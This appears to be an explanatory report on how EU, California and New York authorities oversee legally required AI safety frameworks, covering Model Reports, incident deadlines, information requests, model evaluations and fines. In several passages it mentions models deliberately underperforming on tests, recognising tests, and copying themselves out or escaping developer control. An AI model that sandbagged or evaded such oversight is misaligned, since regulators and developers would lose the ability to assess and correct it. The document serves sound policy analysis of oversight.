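# How Regulators Check Compliance with Legally Required AI Safety Frameworks

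## From voluntary safety frameworks to legal duties

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. These risks include a model giving expert help with making a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Laws in the European Union, California and New York have since made them a legal duty for the largest developers, although New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Public authorities therefore now have to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

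### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on a conditional commitment. The developer names a dangerous ability (the threshold), tests whether a model has it, and applies certain safeguards if it does.

OpenAI went through these steps in public in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has a cybersecurity threshold named Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets this threshold if, when suitably equipped, it can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without human guidance. OpenAI already suspected that its new model Astra might reach this level. After running more evaluations, it concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold it had written, and accepted that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards.

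Commitments like this one come with detailed procedures. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding which are acceptable. METR drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 whose chapter on severe risks appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the Code commit to defining measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. For each tier, they describe the safeguards it would require. They also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain when during development they will run quick checks and how they divide responsibility for all this within the company.

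Much of this can stay general, since signatories must provide only a "high-level description" of their processes and safeguards. That could matter a lot for enforcement, because the vaguer a commitment is, the harder it is to show that the developer broke it.

The two American laws require frameworks to address the same ten topics. Some match the Code, such as thresholds, safeguards and updates. Others are more specific, requiring a developer to describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers adjusted in training that determine what a model does), how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it runs only internally.

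### From company policy to law

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026 and says these company policies served as a foundation for all three laws. The California and New York acts both contain a finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some of those developers still told the public too little.

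A company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not get the required safeguards ready in time. The commitment was softer than many readers assumed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, arguing that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument but think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by August 2026.

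Developers can still make such changes under the new laws, but they must disclose them. In California and New York, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Signatories of the EU's Code keep a log of what they changed and why, and they give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days. So a developer that regrets a commitment can often amend it instead of breaking it. Anthropic gave the need to disclose changes as a reason to welcome the California law, under which commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

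Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and other legal requirements. It is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework". Anyone checking whether the company has broken the law first has to check which document a given commitment comes from.

The duty is most direct in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words.

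The EU takes a less direct route to requiring frameworks. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Code of Practice, signatories commit to creating a framework, implementing it and keeping it current, and to sending the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can decline to sign and show by other means that they meet the Act. For signatories, the Commission has announced that it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

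| Law | Who must have a framework | Start dates | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 training operations) that sign the Code; other such providers may show compliance by other means | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025: 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
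| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers: a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue, with affiliates, above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports; the Attorney General sues |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same two thresholds | 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) administers the law; the Attorney General sues |

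An operation is a single arithmetic step in training, and lawmakers use the total number as a rough measure of a model's likely capability. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. Crossing it creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They warned that the number of models above the threshold could reach the hundreds within a few years unless the Commission adjusted the threshold.

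In the two states, a company that has trained such a large model but earns less than $500 million a year does not need a framework. It must still publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Both statutes concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or an unsupervised cyberattack.

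In the EU, providers had to meet their duties for new models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties for the first year. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe that year as a time of informal collaboration between companies and the AI Office's technical staff. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

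California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement is much closer to California's law and adopts its thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) covered Hochul's plan for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

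### Adherence and adequacy

A supervisor might want to know whether a developer follows its framework (adherence) and whether the framework is good enough to keep risk acceptable (adequacy).

A developer can adhere to its safety framework even when the framework is inadequate. Suppose the framework requires it to give every new model a written biology exam, and to add filters against weapons questions if the model scores above 80%. The developer always gives the exam, and its latest model scores 70%, so it can release the model without filters and still adhere fully to the framework. But if the exam tests textbook knowledge, and the real danger is that the model can help an amateur troubleshoot failing laboratory work, the framework is inadequate. Now suppose the developer replaces the exam with a demanding laboratory trial under outside biologists, but releases its next model two weeks before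 the trial ends because a rival has launched a model. The framework may now be adequate, but the developer has failed to adhere to it.

An official checking whether a company has followed its safety framework needs dates, test results and records of who approved what. Checking whether the framework is adequate requires judging whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, and specialists disagree about both.

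Records cannot always show whether a developer followed its framework, because the developer usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic conceded that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. A legal duty to comply probably strengthens that incentive, and it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

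The American statutes mainly require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and a developer that fails to do so is liable for a civil penalty. The framework must cover the ten topics, but neither statute sets a level to which the safeguards must reduce risk.

Signatories of the EU's Code commit both to having an adequate framework and to following it. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", and they have to justify why their tiers and safeguards keep risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Once a model is on the market, they must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or earlier if they have reason to think that something has undermined it, for example after a serious incident. The reassessment covers both adequacy and adherence. For adherence, the developer lists every departure from its framework and the reasons for it. This arrangement is stronger than the American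 one, at least on paper, though the developer still makes the first judgement on both adequacy and adherence.

### Four tasks of a supervisor

Supervising a framework involves four separate tasks, and an authority may be well equipped for one but have no power to do another.

The first is receiving information. Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports have to reach an official who can read them. All three laws provide for this in some form, but officials mostly receive developers' accounts of themselves.

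The second task is to verify that account, which requires evidence the developer does not control. An official might test the model, demand internal records and compare them with the published claims, or hear from an employee who saw what happened. Without some step like this, a regulator can detect a missing or contradictory report, but not a false one that is internally consistent.

The third task is ordering changes, such as a new safeguard, a limit on who can use a model, or its withdrawal from the market. This matters most when the framework itself is too weak. In California or New York, a court can penalise little if a developer follows a weak framework that covers the ten topics and is truthful about it.

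Punishment comes fourth. A penalty applies to a breach that has already happened. The prospect of one may deter future breaches, but paying it does not make a model safer. An authority that can only punish has to wait for a violation and then prove it, which raises the problem of verification again.

The European Commission can request documents and information, evaluate models, request measures (up to a recall) and impose fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the AI Act's enforcement rules. The two states have fewer powers and split them between offices. In each state, one office receives the reports and the Attorney General can go to court for penalties. Neither state's law expressly allows any official to test a model or make a developer strengthen its framework.

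## What the EU AI Office receives under the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories send the AI Office and when. Providers submit the documents through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission uses to keep them confidential.

### One model's paperwork

Take an imaginary company that has signed the Code and is planning its first model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations. On 1 February 2027 it works out that the training run will pass the threshold. It wants to release the model on 1 September. These are its deadlines:

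| Step | Deadline | Rule | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Two weeks after the company knows the model will pass the threshold | AI Act, Article 52(1) | 15 February 2027 |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | Measure 1.1 | 15 March 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirmation | Measure 1.4 | 22 March 2027 |
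| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | Measure 7.7 | 1 September 2027 |
| Full Model Report, if the company uses the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | Measure 7.7 | 22 September 2027 |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | Measure 7.6 | 1 March 2028 |
| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Five business days after the company confirms the update | Measure 7.7 | Depends on the update |
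| Reassess the framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if something undermines it | Measure 1.3 | 1 September 2028 |

The AI Act itself requires the notification, so companies that have not signed the Code must submit it too. It mainly contains an estimate of the number of computing operations needed for training and an explanation of how the company reached that estimate. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. It expects companies to make the estimate before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance anyway. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before the public does. If a company contests the presumption of systemic risk, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

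"Confirming" a framework means the company's own approvers have signed it off. The AI Office does not approve it. In the example, the AI Office receives the framework more than five months before release. But a company that realises late that its model has passed the threshold could confirm its framework two weeks before launch and send it to the AI Office a week later.

A company can send the AI Office its Model Report on the same day it releases the model, because the Code sets no waiting period for the AI Office to read it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late. The company must then send an interim version without delay, containing its reasons for releasing the model (Measure 7.2) and any wider changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The interim version does not have to include the test results, so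 the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees its test results.

A company must also update the report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For most such events, the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time". If the company changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change, though the AI Office may not see the update until five business days after the company confirms it. The company can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it in less than a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model.

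A model that the company uses only in-house does not trigger a Model Report at all, because the Code ties the report to release.

### Serious incidents

Measure 9.3 sets a different reporting deadline for each kind of harm. Each period runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
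|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Suppose the imaginary company learns on 10 November 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network. It has until 15 November to report the cybersecurity breach. If a patient died as a result, it has until 20 November to report the death. A company may miss these deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

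The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. The company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Measure 9.4 requires the company to keep the records for at least five years.

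A company reports only the incidents it connects to its model, so Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but their report on a serious incident must include any pattern of near misses that they can reasonably connect to it.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says that the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, and that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, compares the reports with data-breach notices and says it remains to be seen whether filing will be treated that way in practice.

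### Reading a Model Report

The Model Report has five parts. An official could learn a lot from a desk review of them, mainly by comparing them with the framework the AI Office already holds.

The first part describes the model (Measure 7.1). It covers the architecture and training in outline, the model's versions, and how the company intends the model to behave, including which topics it should refuse. It also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The description must also cover the model's uses, including in developing or overseeing other models. An official can check that the description is complete and, once the model is released, use an ordinary account to test whether it refuses what it should. To confirm how the company uses the model internally, the official would need internal logs or a conversation with staff.

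The company must also justify its decision to go ahead (Measure 7.2) by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, stating its safety margins, and giving the conditions under which the justification would stop holding. This is probably the most useful part of the report for checking adherence. Suppose the framework requires both filters and a laboratory trial for any model that scores above 60% on a test of virology troubleshooting. If the report gives a score of 64% and describes only the filters, the official has found a likely breach without access to the model. The company must also explain how it made the decision, but the official would need meeting minutes, messages or interviews to find out whether, say, the safety team had objected.

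The third and longest part (Measure 7.3) contains the evidence. For each relevant test, the company provides the results, the tasks, the scoring method and, where they exist, the scores of human testers for comparison. It also provides at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. The samples can show that a grader marked correct answers as wrong, or that the model refused a task it could have done.

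Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs in a test, five random samples would include no spoiled runs about 59% of the time. With fifty samples, that falls to about 0.5%, so the AI Office's right to ask for more samples is important. The AI Office also cannot verify from the document that the company drew the samples at random.

Officials will find it much harder to judge on paper whether the testers tried hard enough. A model can score badly because it lacks an ability, because its testers gave it poor tools, or because it deliberately underperformed. The Code requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and the company must describe in its report how they met this requirement. An official who doubted a low score would need to rerun the test, ideally on a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The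 company must also report how much access and other resources the testers had, which is easier to check. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, so a company that allowed only four would need to explain why.

Measure 7.3 also covers safeguards and security. An official can check whether the report includes every safeguard in the framework and whether the company admits the safeguards' limits, but someone has to attack a filter to find out whether it withstands a determined attacker. Even access to the model would not help much in checking security. For example, the Code expects companies to keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, and only someone who can inspect the company's systems could tell whether the register is complete. The last item in this part is an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over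 the next six months, which an official can compare with what the company later does.

The fourth part contains any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers (Measure 7.4). These reports are the main part of the Model Report that the company does not write, and an official can ask the evaluators about them directly. Confidentiality agreements may limit what this part includes. If nobody from outside tested the model, the company has to justify that.

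The fifth part covers developments that change the broader risks, such as a much cheaper training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow (Measure 7.5). An official can assess what the company discloses but has almost no way to notice what it leaves out, though the researchers who made the discovery would know.

The AI Office can ask for more information about some of these gaps. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release and provide them on request. They also keep track of key risk management decisions. These are still the company's own records, but many are written before the company knows what an official will ask, which makes them harder to tailor.

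### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the company's own staff. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, must know the risk being tested, and must be able to keep information secure. The company chooses them and explains its choice in the Model Report. It must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

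A company can do without them in two situations. One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the new model: the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor differences that do not matter for the risk, and it has no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

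If the imaginary company released a smaller, cheaper model in December 2027, it could probably use the September model as its reference and skip outside testing. Its next flagship would probably score higher and need outside testers. This seems a sensible way to reserve scarce evaluators for the models that matter most. However, the company makes the comparison itself, partly from lightweight benchmarks that it runs.

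The other situation is that the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to wait for an evaluator to become available. The Commission has said it will consider how new the field of outside evaluation is in its enforcement, so it may accept this reason fairly readily in the early years.

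After a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

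### What signing changes

A company that refuses to sign the Code, or withdraws later, must still meet the duties in the AI Act itself. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy, and Article 55 contains the duties on severe risk.

Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. But the Code says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still broken Article 55. That looks unlikely while the Commission regards the Code as adequate. The Commission may also reduce a fine for a company that has carried out its commitments.

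Non-signatories have to tell the AI Office how they comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they are doing. Signatories get "increased trust", and the AI Office said that at first it would treat those that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith.

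A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, so a stricter version would bind only the companies that signed it.

### Who has signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. By February 2026 there were 29, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed only 21 full signatories, plus one company that had signed a single chapter, and did not explain the decrease. The change probably matters little for safety frameworks, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained, while Accexible, one of the companies no longer listed after April, is a small firm. Shortly before enforcement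 began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the partial signatory. It announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025). Outlook Business reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. For safety frameworks, xAI is in the same position as a full signatory, but it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

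Meta declined to sign the Code and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls Meta the most prominent non-signatory and argues that it will have a real incentive to join only if the AI Office visibly asks non-signatories for more. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either.

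In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The taskforce's March meeting covered forecasts of when models will reach new risk tiers. Measure 1.1 lets companies give these forecasts as ranges or probabilities and draw on joint estimates, so forecasts may be hard to compare unless companies agree on a method. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use models and how models behave in practice could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information could reveal problems that pre-release tests missed, but the companies hold most of it.

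### Can the AI Office rely on what companies write?

Under this system, the company being supervised writes most of the evidence. Christoph warns that the EU could end up with paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains no safety information anyone can act on. Outside researchers can do little to correct this, because Measure 10.2 only requires companies to publish summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

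The Code's provisions answer the criticism better than the Commission does. The Commission's case for trusting signatories is that they are transparent about their measures, but a company can be open about its measures and still test badly. Under the Code, the samples exist "to facilitate independent interpretation" of test results, and outside evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received. To mislead the AI Office, a company would have to keep its framework, Model Report, samples and internal records consistent with one another, and hope that its evaluators did not contradict them.

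A company that believes a weak test is adequate is harder to catch, because its documents will all be consistent with each other. To find the weakness, the AI Office would have to run its own tests on the model or get someone else to test it.

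## How the European Commission can investigate and fine an AI provider

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for its own tests and to fine a company that refuses. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act cover its powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models and require changes, and Article 101 covers fines. On 20 July, the Commission adopted more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Authorities in the EU's member states can ask the Commission to act, but only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers.

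### What starts an investigation

The AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories follow the Code, so it can start asking questions on its own initiative, for example when an official notices that a Model Report contradicts the company's framework. But the Future of Life Institute thinks prompts from outside may be important because the Commission has promised to trust signatories more.

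Some complaints could come from downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own products, such as a firm selling a medical assistant that runs on another company's model. Under *Article 89*, such a firm can complain to the AI Office if it describes the facts, names the provision it thinks the developer broke and explains why. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* has a form for this and encourages complainants to attach evidence.

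Downstream providers receive technical documentation from the developer and know the model better than most people, but they mainly see how it behaves. The medical firm might discover that one of the developer's filters does not work, but it would rarely find out that the developer had skipped a test before release. It might also hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

Members of the public have no equivalent right. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties of model providers. The Future of Life Institute suggests that someone could instead complain to a national market surveillance authority (a body that checks products on sale), which could then ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needed this for its own work. The Institute acknowledges that this reading of the Act still needs to be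 confirmed in practice.

The Commission has also recruited 60 independent experts to advise it, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the facts and give reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires support from at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 people if the panel has 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

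A complaint from a downstream provider has to allege an infringement, but an alert from the panel does not. The panel could therefore issue an alert about a model whose developer fully followed its framework, if the framework had missed a danger.

### Talks before formal demands

Most supervision will probably start with talks between the AI Office and companies. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. It held them during the first year, planned to continue or even intensify them after August 2026, and may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

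The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. Before an access request, for example, officials can use the dialogue to ask about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

Informal talks are quick, and a company's engineers may speak more openly in them than its lawyers would in writing. However, the public cannot see what the AI Office asked or which answers it accepted. Misleading answers may also be harder to punish, because the relevant ground for fines mainly covers formal requests.

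### Information requests

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires companies to write and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

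The Commission sets the deadline for a company to answer. No rule fixes its length, but the Commission must consider the interests of everyone involved. A company can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether the company has given good enough reasons and whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The power to request documents is probably the Commission's most useful one for checking whether a company follows its framework. Suppose the framework requires the head of safety to approve every release in writing. The Commission can ask for the approval, its date, and any messages in which staff objected to the release. A Model Report can leave out records like these.

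The company still does the searching, and if it replies that nobody objected, Article 91 gives officials no way to search its messages themselves. The risk of a fine will therefore deter a dishonest company mainly if it fears that someone else, such as an outside evaluator or a former employee, could contradict it. The company remains fully responsible for a wrong answer even if its lawyers send it.

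### Tests of the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and in that case it does not have to request information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

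When it needs access to the model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies what the company must provide and by when. The Act mentions access through an API (an interface that lets software send questions to the model) and access to source code. The Implementing Regulation adds several other kinds. It does not explain what they are for, but testers could use them roughly as follows:

| Type of access | What testers could do with it |
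|---|---|
| API | Run thousands of test questions on the model that customers use |
| Source code | Examine how the filters and other safeguards work |
| Model weights | Retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then measure what it can do |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state while the model runs | Look for signs that the model recognises a test or is deliberately underperforming |
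| Hosting infrastructure | Check that the company is running the version of the model it gave the testers |

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and the regulation does not cap access at that level. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a test of whether a chatbot refuses questions about explosives would probably not justify asking for a copy of the model's weights.

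Companies must also make sure that technical limits do not seriously hinder the testing. Developers normally restrict how many questions a user can send per minute, but testing a model as an agent may require many long runs. The Commission's decision can therefore set minimum speeds and volumes.

The Commission may require the company to turn off any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company with these logs could learn the test questions and train its next model on them. It could also see which dangers the Commission was investigating and prepare its answers.

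Turning off logs creates a security risk, because developers also use them to detect attackers and misuse. An account with deep access and no logging would be a valuable target for someone trying to steal the weights. The regulation partly addresses this risk by requiring outside experts to maintain security protocols. It does not explain how the Commission would confirm that the company had stopped logging, so officials would either need technical access to check or have to trust the company.

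The AI Office can do the testing itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission may choose them from a standing list after a public call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. To judge an expert's independence, it considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the Commission has appointed the expert before. It also looks at contracts between the expert and any AI provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

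The regulation requires the Commission to take an expert's recent contract into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban could have left very few candidates, because evaluators often gain experience with the most capable models by working with the companies that make them. The Commission still faces a difficult choice between experts who know the models well and experts with no recent ties to the industry.

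Providers can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, which makes it hard for a provider to remove an expert it merely dislikes. It may also end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

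An evaluation is less useful for finding out whether managers followed their own rules. Employee-level access under these provisions covers the model and the systems around it, so it would not obviously include the minutes of the meeting where managers decided to release the model.

### Changing or withdrawing a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider. The word sounds mild, but ignoring such a request is a ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

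- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it

The first item covers documentation, copyright and, under Article 54, the duty of providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Surprisingly, it does not cover the duties on severe risk in Article 55, so the Commission seems to need an evaluation before it can request that a company strengthen inadequate safeguards.

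The third item, which covers withdrawing a model, does not require an evaluation. Under a literal reading, the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model more easily than it could ask for an extra filter. Courts would probably not accept a withdrawal where a filter would have been enough, since any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Still, the possibility of a withdrawal gives the Commission a strong position in talks with providers. Article 94 gives providers the general procedural rights of EU product law, such as a chance to be heard before a measure is taken, unless the matter is too urgent.

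A company can avoid a requested measure by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If it commits to safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the commitment legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by committing to change their behaviour. He thinks this approach could produce results without years of litigation if the first commitments are specific.

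Binding commitments would also be harder to abandon than a safety framework, because once the Commission has adopted a decision, the company can no longer drop them simply by publishing a new version of its framework.

It is less clear what happens if the company breaks its binding commitment. The Commission can reopen the closed proceedings, as it can if the company supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 does not list breaching a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to argue that the commitment counts as a requested measure, or prove a breach of the Act itself.

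### Urgent orders

The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent, for example because of a risk of serious damage to health, and the evidence must, at first sight, point to an infringement. The order can prevent a company from making a model available on the market.

An interim measure could be the fastest way to block a dangerous release, but a company might challenge it in court. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and a company could argue that this does not include a power to block a release. The Commission could reply that it can already request a model's withdrawal, and that an interim measure only lets it act sooner.

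### From formal proceedings to a decision

The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, but it can request information, test the model and ask for changes before then. If it later finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. If the case began with a downstream provider's complaint, the Commission must let that provider comment before closing it.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they only provide evidence and are proportionate in length. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

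Three weeks is a short time to answer a case about complicated tests, although the company can ask for an extension and will usually know a lot about the case from earlier requests. It cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it may have to study the evidence and write its reply in the same three weeks.

The company itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. To have the full, unredacted file examined, it must hire outside lawyers, economists or technical experts and give their names to the Commission. These experts may not tell the company what the documents contain. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be informed.

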